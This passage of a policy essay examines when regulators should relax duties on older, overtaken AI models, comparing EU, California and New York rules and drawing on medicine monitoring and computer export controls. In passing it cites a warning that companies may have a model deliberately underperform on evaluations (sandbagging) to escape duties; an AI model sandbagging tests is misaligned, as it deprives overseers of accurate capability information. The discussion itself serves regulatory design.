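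GPT-4 easily meets this condition on general ability. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores almost 15 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so the exemption could have applied from August 2025. Grok-3 seems to qualify too, because it scored below GPT-5, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 now scores slightly above GPT-5.

General scores may not be enough, though, because the Code refers to a model's capabilities without naming a test. A careful provider would compare the two models on each dangerous task before it stopped protecting the weights, because it could not recall them once they were stolen.

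The exemption covers only security. A provider can't use it to remove the filter that stops customers from getting help with malware, even though an open-weight model might give them the same help. This limit is probably too cautious for some filters, but it avoids the mistake of treating a model with working safeguards as an alternative for criminals.

#### Models that are similarly safe or safer

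The broadest relaxation applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been judged acceptable. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. It has to show that:

- it can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
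- no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards would make it materially riskier.

The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, and the provider needs to know it well, so in practice the two models being compared usually come from the same company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe and give the other two similar safeguards, it can do less for them.

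The same reasoning works for an older model. Suppose OpenAI fully assesses a new model and finds its biological risk acceptable. GPT-4 scores lower on every relevant test and uses the same filters, so OpenAI could treat it as similarly safe for that risk. It would no longer have to give outside evaluators free access to GPT-4 to study that risk. If the comparison held for every risk, OpenAI could also skip the scheduled reports and the public summary of its findings.

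This is similar to the baseline Anderljung and colleagues proposed, in which evidence that a strong model lacks a dangerous capability also counts as evidence that weaker models lack it. But here the strong model may be safe only because of its safeguards. If the new model has a much better filter than GPT-4, its good result is little evidence that GPT-4 is safe, and the comparison fails. A provider that lets an old model's safeguards decay therefore loses the lighter treatment.

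The Code has a weaker provision for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, such as GPT-4 and Grok-3. Such a model can serve as a reference without a full assessment if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But a model may have caused no known disaster only because its filter worked. This matters little when the reference is GPT-4, since only models no more capable than GPT-4 can benefit, but it matters more with Grok-3, which is more capable.

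#### What doesn't get lighter

The Code requires signatories to report incidents for as long as a model is in use. A signatory has two days to send a first report after learning that its model led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. So if a court or an investigation linked a chatbot to a user's suicide, the provider would have to report it even if the chatbot had fallen behind the frontier.

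Record-keeping duties outlast most models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, and incident records for at least five years. Counted from GPT-4's release, the ten-year minimum would run until March 2033.

Active monitoring ends when the model leaves the market. That works for a hosted model, which stops running when its provider switches it off. But it might let the developer of an open-weight model delete the download page and stop monitoring while other people keep using their copies.

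### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how it compares with other models. The law never covered GPT-4, but it covers Grok-3 and will continue to do so however far Grok-3 falls behind, unless the legislature changes the definition.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. xAI released Grok-3 almost a year before the law took effect, so it doesn't have to publish a report for that model unless it releases a substantially modified version.

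Other duties continue after a model falls behind, and they cover Grok-3 as well as xAI's newest model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, follow it and review it every year. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

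If xAI's revenue fell below SB 53's limit, it would no longer have the duties of a large developer, but it would still have to report incidents because the law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model. This only partly solves the problem of companies that leave the frontier, because the law would not cover a company that bought Grok-3's weights without training a frontier model of its own.

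SB 53 also handles marginal risk differently from the EU's Code. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can disregard information that the public could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. The developer therefore can't drop an older model's risk from the assessment merely because many other models now give the same dangerous advice. The drawback is that a developer may have to keep managing a risk that its own precautions can no longer reduce.

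From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. If the legislature raised the threshold above Grok-3's training compute, it would have the same difficulty as the Commission.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach after amendments in early 2026. It gives large developers less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. GPT-4 again falls below the compute threshold and Grok-3 above it, and neither model's status changes when newer models overtake it.

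### The two models compared

The draft federal bill that Anthropic has been promoting would work differently from the state laws. It would apply the same harm test to old and new models, and GPT-4 almost certainly wouldn't meet it. Both GPT-4 and Grok-3 would drop out of the bill's periodic assessments of frontier models if "frontier" were defined relative to other models, but Grok-3 might stay in if the definition were fixed.

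| Regime | GPT-4 | Grok-3 | Effect of falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk; must comply by August 2027 if still on the market | The same | None automatically; the late deadline exempts models that providers retire first |
| EU Code of Practice | No scheduled six-monthly reports; probably exempt from security | The same | Relaxes some duties by design; incident reports and records remain |
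| California's SB 53 | Never covered | Framework and incident reports; no transparency report unless substantially modified | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Never covered | Covered from January 2027 | None |
| Draft federal bill | Could be blocked only if it met the harm test | The same | Depends on how the final text defines a frontier model |

The Code is the only one of these that clearly relaxes duties because a model has been overtaken, and the trigger depends on the duty. Scheduled reports stop when the same company releases a better model, security requirements can stop when an open-weight model does better, and the other reductions require a comparison of safety. A company could therefore stop the scheduled reports on a model long before it could stop securing the weights.

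The statutes are less deliberate. GPT-4 falls outside the state laws because of the amount of compute OpenAI used to train it, and California doesn't require a transparency report for Grok-3 because of its release date. Neither fact has much to do with whether the model is dangerous now. If xAI trained an identical copy of Grok-3 from scratch and released it tomorrow as a new model, California would require the report, and the EU would expect compliance immediately instead of in August 2027.

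## How to decide when to relax

A regulator that wanted to relax duties deliberately, instead of leaving it to definitions and deadlines, would need a rule for when to do so. It could wait a fixed time or until the model is a certain distance behind the frontier. It could also ask for tests showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or assess the model's overall risk. Each of these options generally takes more work than the one before. The regulator need not use the same rule for every duty.

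### A fixed time

A regulator needs only a model's release date to apply a time limit, and the provider can plan for the change years ahead. But waiting alone produces no evidence about whether the model is safe. A one-year limit would end the duties on a model that nobody had tested, and keep them for months on one that careful tests had already cleared.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest a better version. They sort models into classes by assessed risk, including one for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain. The developer of such a model would limit high-risk parties' access to its weights and watch closely for new techniques that make it more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk had turned up after perhaps 12 months of monitoring, a regulator could reclassify the model as posing no severe risk. A model with a known severe risk wouldn't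 qualify, however old it was.

The weak point is that a company can avoid finding clear evidence by not looking for it. Another of their proposals helps with this. Developers would repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment about every three months, and before any large update, taking account of new ways to improve the model. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 97 per cent agreed that AI labs should keep testing models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. If a regulator made these checks a condition of reclassification, a model would have to pass about four of them in its 12 months. The regulator would still have to decide how light a check could be. Rerunning a hacking test with the best software published since the last check seems like a sensible minimum.

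A provider could exploit a time limit by releasing a model early to a few customers, so that the clock runs while hardly anyone uses it, or by continuing to add new abilities to an old release. To prevent this, the regulator can start the clock when the model comes into wide use and restart it after a significant update.

### A distance from the frontier

To decide whether a model is far enough behind the frontier, the regulator needs a common set of tests, current scores and a chosen gap. With a gap of 15 points on Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 would have qualified for relaxation by June 2026, but GPT-5, then about 11 points behind, would not have.

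Relaxing a model's duties once it falls behind the frontier is a good rule for duties that exist only to track the frontier. For duties that guard against a fixed danger, the rule can relax them too early or too late. If rivals improve quickly, the regulator relaxes the duties on a model that is as dangerous as ever. If progress stalls, a harmless leading model keeps its duties indefinitely. The rule is also hard to plan for, because the date when duties relax depends on when other companies release their models.

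A company could make its own model fall behind sooner by releasing a better one, or pick a benchmark on which the old model does badly. Heim and Koessler warn that companies may choose their evaluations strategically or have a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). A company usually has a strong reason not to do this with a new model, because it wants high scores to show customers, but low scores do much less harm to an old model's reputation. The regulator should therefore choose the tests in advance and have someone other than the company run them.

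### A demonstrated lack of dangerous capability

Under a rule based on capability, the model's age and rank don't matter. Skilled evaluators must test it separately for each danger, with its safeguards off, and allow a margin for later improvements. They may still miss a capability that the model has, since, as Heim and Koessler point out, small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. The opposite error is probably common too, with developers keeping their duties for a harmless old model because nobody has paid for a thorough test.

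A regulator could reduce the burden by clearing a whole generation of models at once. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a compute threshold just above the best existing models. Developers would test every model that crosses it, and the regulator would impose restrictions only if the tests found dangerous capabilities. If the new generation had none, the threshold would go up. According to the article, leading models tend to arrive in waves with similar abilities, so test results from a wave are some evidence about every model in it.

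That would let a threshold change in response to evidence. But a higher threshold would also exempt later, better models trained with the same compute. The article takes no position on whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest exempting models that are weaker than ones already shown to be safe, which would also reduce testing. But a weaker model may still have a dangerous skill that the stronger one lacks, and they warn that the information needed to compare models may be sensitive and hard to interpret.

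These objections were made about models that don't exist yet, and they are strongest in that case. Evaluators can run the same dangerous-capability tests on an older model and a stronger one, and see whether the older model does worse on all of them. This isn't proof, but it's much better than predicting a model's abilities from a description of how a company plans to train it.

Capability tests are easier to game than training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that evaluators can shape a result through how they choose methods and interpret findings. Developers can also train a model to get a particular score on a known benchmark without changing what it can do. Keeping test questions secret helps with this. The influence of evaluators is harder to deal with, and is a good reason not to let providers choose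 their own.

### A full risk assessment

A full assessment covers what the model can do, who can use it, what alternatives those users have, how many of them want to do harm, and how well other people can defend themselves. Unlike a capability test, it can justify dropping a filter because defences have improved or because the filter no longer stops anyone.

Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal way to decide whether a safeguard is necessary, but call them "still highly immature". Assessors have very little history to work from and an enormous number of possible scenarios to consider, so they have to rely on models and expert judgement, and may miss an important scenario. Heim and Koessler therefore think these estimates should inform a decision but not determine it.

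An assessment is also the easiest of the four methods to skew. If an assessor calculates the risk by multiplying four guesses, and each guess is half what it should be, the result is a sixteenth of the true risk, though each guess might look reasonable on its own. To guard against this, the regulator can ask for the assumptions in writing and have a second team choose its own.

### A worked example

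The simplest kind of risk assessment compares what a duty costs with the harm it prevents. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A regulator keeps a duty on an older hosted model as long as

p × H × r > c

where p is the yearly chance of severe harm through the model, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the duty averts, and c is the yearly cost of the duty. If an attacker whom the duty stops would simply do the same damage with another model, the duty hasn't averted anything, so r should leave that attack out.

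Suppose that p is 0.1 per cent and H is $5 billion. The expected harm is then $5 million a year.

| Duty | Share averted (r) | Yearly cost (c) | Harm averted a year if p = 0.1% | Harm averted a year if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluation | 10% | $2 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Incident reporting | 5% | $50,000 | $0.25 million | $2.5 million |

At first, repeated evaluation costs four times as much as it saves, so the regulator can drop it. Incident reporting averts only half as much harm as repeated evaluation but costs very little, so the regulator should keep it. If new software then makes the model better at hacking and p rises to one per cent, repeated evaluation saves $5 million a year and costs $2 million, so the regulator should bring it back.

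Solving the formula for p shows that repeated evaluation is worthwhile when p is above 0.4 per cent, and incident reporting when p is above 0.02 per cent. The regulator therefore doesn't need an exact value for p and only has to judge whether it is above or below these thresholds.

Even that may be hard. Suppose the assessors think p is most likely 0.1 per cent, but see a one in ten chance that they have missed something and it is really five per cent. The average, weighted by likelihood, is 0.59 per cent. At that value repeated evaluation saves almost $3 million a year, so the regulator should keep it, although it should drop it if p is 0.1 per cent. Errors of this size are quite possible. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters expected about five times as many people in the AI group to finish as did.

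The formula also counts only the harm that evaluation averts directly, although test results are one of the main ways a regulator learns what p is. If the regulator drops the tests completely, p could rise to one per cent without anyone noticing that the tests should come back. So it makes sense to replace an expensive evaluation with a cheap one and to keep incident reports.

The more serious omission is that some relaxations can't be undone. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an old hosted model, and banning this averts 20 per cent of the expected harm but costs $1.5 million a year in lost business and research. If p is 0.1 per cent, the ban averts $1 million of expected harm a year, so lifting it appears to gain $0.5 million a year.

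The calculation changes if there is also a one in ten chance that, after the first year, somebody finds a technique that permanently raises p to one per cent. Once that happened, the ban would be worth $10 million a year, and being without it would mean a net loss of $8.5 million a year. If the regulator could bring the ban back, it could take the gain now and respond when the technique appeared. But nobody can recall published weights, so each year after the first has an expected loss of $0.4 million (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 8.5), and by the end of the third year the expected losses exceed the first year's gain. On these figures, the regulator has good reason to relax a duty only if it can restore it later.

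### New medicines in the European Union

Medicines regulators have long used a fixed time limit. The EU approves medicines on evidence from trials with a limited number of patients, so rarer side effects may show up only once many more people take them. Under rules adopted in 2010 and extended in 2012, certain medicines therefore go on a list for additional monitoring. Their leaflets carry a black triangle and a sentence asking people to report side effects.

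Medicines leave the list in two ways. If a medicine is listed only because it contains a new active substance or is a new biological medicine, the regulation of the European Union (2012) requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to remove it five years after a reference date. Medicines listed because regulators demanded a further safety study or approved them on conditions stay until the company has met its obligations. EMA's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* records that in July 2026 the agency added eight centrally authorised medicines and removed five, all because of the five-year limit.

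An AI regulator could copy this distinction. Extra duties that apply only because a model is new can end on a set date. If testers have found something worrying, such as unexpected skill with pathogens, the duties should continue until the question is resolved. When additional monitoring of a medicine ends, companies and regulators still collect reports of side effects for as long as it is on sale. This is a good precedent for continuing to collect incident reports on older models.

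The second way off the list caused problems, however. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019), the list grew from 105 medicines in April 2013 to 2,099 in December 2016. By then 88 per cent of the entries were there because regulators had demanded a safety study, and many of those medicines had been on the market for years. When two medicines had the same active substance, some patients assumed that the one without the triangle was safer. Some national regulators doubted that listing such old products was useful. A rule that kept AI models under strict duties until every study was finished could easily leave many old models under those duties in the same way.

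It isn't even clear that the triangle works. EMA compared reports of side effects for 11 medicines in the 12 months before and after they joined the list. Reporting rose significantly for two of the five that contained a new active substance, but for none of the six listed because of a safety study. It fell for three of those six. EMA warned that the sample was too small to support a conclusion and that reporting might have changed for other reasons. In the terms of the worked example, regulators still didn't know r after more than three years. An AI regulator would be more likely to learn r if it recorded from the beginning what each duty uncovered.

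The comparison has limits. Patients don't take a medicine in order to cause harm, and their doctors have every reason to report a bad reaction, whereas a criminal hides what a model helped to do. Five years of ordinary use therefore says more about a medicine than about a model's potential for misuse. A medicine also can't become more potent because somebody has published new software. And five years is longer than most hosted models stay on the market, so an AI regulator using this limit would rarely relax anything. (EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to overhaul the legislation on medicines, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, so the scheme itself may change.)

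### American limits on computer exports

The US government has already had to decide what to do about a fixed limit on a technology that keeps improving. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design nuclear weapons. The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

In January 1996 the US government raised the limit for most licence-free computer exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). It set separate limits for countries such as China and Russia, with a lower one for military buyers than for civilian ones. The limit for these countries was 28,000 MTOPS by August 2000, and in January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit office,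 the GAO, reports seven revisions since 1993 and an almost thousandfold increase.

There was good reason to keep raising the limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit had stayed in force, an ordinary office computer would have run at three or more times that limit.

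But the government tended to relax the limit before it had checked the consequences. The 1996 decision relied on a Stanford University study that called these computers uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked the evidence for this and hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. The Department of Energy didn't finish its own study of their use in nuclear weapons development until June 1998. By then, GAO (1998) reported, computers had gone to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

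Congress responded with a law that required the president to justify any further increase. The justification had to cover three things:

- how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries;
- all the military uses to which such computers could be put;
- how those uses would affect national security.

The requirement about other countries is the most relevant to older AI models. Export officials checked it through a procedure called a foreign availability assessment, in which they determined whether buyers could get products of comparable quality from non-American sources in large enough quantities to make the American controls ineffective. In AI regulation, the equivalent question is whether the people a safeguard is meant to stop can get comparable help from a model without working safeguards.

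Officials didn't carry out this assessment before the 2002 increase. A computer industry group had asked for a higher limit, and officials said a study was unnecessary because the industry had made its case informally. The president's report to Congress predicted that ten companies would soon be selling machines at the new level. When GAO's auditors asked the companies in May 2002, only one was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to. The report also contained little analysis of military uses and didn't discuss what China or Russia, which already knew how to use such computers, might do with faster ones.

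The State Department replied that controls couldn't work anyway, because a country could link many weaker computers together. That may have been a better argument than the one in the president's report, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers weren't equivalent to a single powerful one. Other countries soon accepted a higher limit. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced a general control level of 190,000 MTOPS, to carry out changes agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates such controls. So perhaps the problem with the 2002 increase was only that it came too early.

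The lesson for AI regulators is to check that alternatives already exist, and to ask someone other than the companies that want the change. A written list of questions is not enough if officials can leave most of them unanswered. GAO recommended proper assessments several times, but the government kept raising the limit without them.

Availability in sufficient quantity would be easier to establish for AI models than for computers, because a single open-weight release can supply everyone, while a foreign company has to build each computer. Quality is harder to compare, because overall scores aren't enough. The commercial argument for relaxing the rules is also weaker for older models. American computer makers feared losing whole markets to foreign rivals, while the provider of an overtaken model mostly wants to save some compliance costs.

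### Writing the rule into law

A regulator can only use a good rule for relaxing regulation if the law lets it revise which models are covered. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any fixed definition to cover the wrong models before long, and they think legislators will leave out a way to update it unless somebody insists. The final draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had no way to update its definition except by adjusting its figures for inflation.

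Legislators have reasons to hesitate before letting an agency revise a law's definition of the models it covers. Companies want to know what the rules will be next year, the agency may lack the expertise to revise the definition well, and it might extend a law about catastrophes to everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting such overreach with a purpose clause, which states what the definition is for and restricts how it can be changed. Under one of their examples, updated definitions could cover only models that are the most advanced so far in at least one field or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Another would direct the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk".

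These two clauses would work well together for older models. Under the first, a model that has fallen behind the frontier can stay in scope if it still increases the risk of the named harm. The second gives the regulator a reason to remove models from scope, but only when it has good evidence. A regulator that knows very little about a model can't meet the standard set by the word "confidently".

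The law should also set a schedule for reviewing its rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies in which all of them said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. The agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". For AI, the interval has to be much shorter. Heim and Koessler would review a compute threshold at least every couple of months.

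Changing a threshold affects every model, so Arnold and Bernardo also recommend exemption processes for individual cases. A model might qualify if it hasn't materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or if people have stopped using it. Arnold and Bernardo say legislators would have to choose whether an exemption requires evidence, who decides on it, and whether it expires, follows a formula, or happens automatically. For an older model, these choices should depend on how bad a mistake would be.

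### A staged procedure

A regulator should relax a rule automatically when a mistake would do little harm, but make the provider prove that relaxing it is safe when a mistake could cause severe harm. If a regulator wrongly ends quarterly reports on an old model, it can ask for them again next month, so the provider shouldn't have to commission a study to stop them. Wrongly removing a filter against help with pathogens could cause severe harm, so the provider should have to produce evidence first. The provider should pay for that evidence because it knows the model best and saves money if the rule is relaxed, and someone independent should check it.

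Restoring a safeguard should require less proof than relaxing it. If a credible report suggests that an old model can now break into hospital computers, the regulator should be able to bring back the safeguard at once and hear the provider's objections afterwards. The US Congress can similarly authorise an agency to put a rule into effect first and take public comments later, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends considering this for AI because the technology develops so quickly.

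A sensible order for a hosted model would start with the duties that are cheapest to restore.

| Duty | When the regulator can relax it | Who has to show this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | The model is clearly behind the frontier and hasn't changed significantly | Nobody; it happens automatically |
| Repeated full evaluations | Testers have found no severe risk in 12 months, and lightweight checks continue every three months | The provider |
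| Misuse safeguards, one danger at a time | Tests without the safeguard leave a wide margin, defences have made the capability harmless, or an unguarded model already gives the same help | The provider, with an independent check |
| Security of the weights | An open-weight model is at least as capable at every dangerous task | The provider, with the regulator's approval |
| Incident reports and records | Not while anyone still uses the model | – |

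The regulator relaxes security requirements late because the theft of a model can't be undone. It keeps the requirements for incident reports and records until the end because they take little effort to meet and because it needs the information to discover its own mistakes.

Each relaxation that depends on evidence should last for a limited time, perhaps a year, and end unless the provider renews it. During that year, any of the following should lead the regulator to reconsider:

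- the model scores above an agreed level in one of the three-monthly checks;
- the provider trains the model further, gives it new tools, or lets customers do so;
- somebody publishes a technique that makes similar models much better at a dangerous task;
- the model, or one very like it, plays a part in a serious incident;
- a defence that justified the relaxation disappears, such as a rule on screening DNA orders;
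- the provider fails to send a report or run a check.

The regulator should restore only the duties that the new evidence concerns. A technique for finding security holes is a reason to bring back the safeguard against hacking, but not the one against help with viruses. The regulator should also set the test level in advance, because a provider can more easily dispute a level that the regulator chooses after seeing the score.

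For a hosted model, this works only if the provider can still carry out the order. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a deployed model quickly. Similarly, a regulator could let a provider switch off a filter if the provider maintains it and shows once a year that the filter can be running again within, say, two days. Maintaining the filter would cost more than deleting it, but far less than building a new one in an emergency.

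With open-weight models, the important decision comes before release. A company that wants to publish the weights of an old hosted model is asking regulators to relax almost every duty at once, permanently. It should have to show that the model is safe without any filter, with a margin to allow for further training by strangers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for some requirements for this reason. Anderljung and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute at which the main rules begin should meet minimum requirements before open release.

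Arnold and Bernardo, by contrast, consider current open models clearly beneficial on balance and might exempt them in general. A regulator could then impose a restriction only by showing that open models materially increase a specific risk, that lighter measures wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. This requirement seems fair to a university that publishes a small model, but it suits a former frontier model less well, because people all over the world would have copies by the time the regulator had proof of harm.

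If the weights are public, there's little reason to delay relaxing the rules. The regulator can immediately end the developer's security duties and any requirement for filters that users can delete. Public laboratories can take over the periodic checks, since they can download the model. If a check finds a new danger, the regulator can order companies that offer the model as a hosted service to restore their safeguards. Nobody can restore safeguards on private copies, so the regulator should also warn the people who can block an attack, such as the makers of the vulnerable software or the companies that sell DNA.
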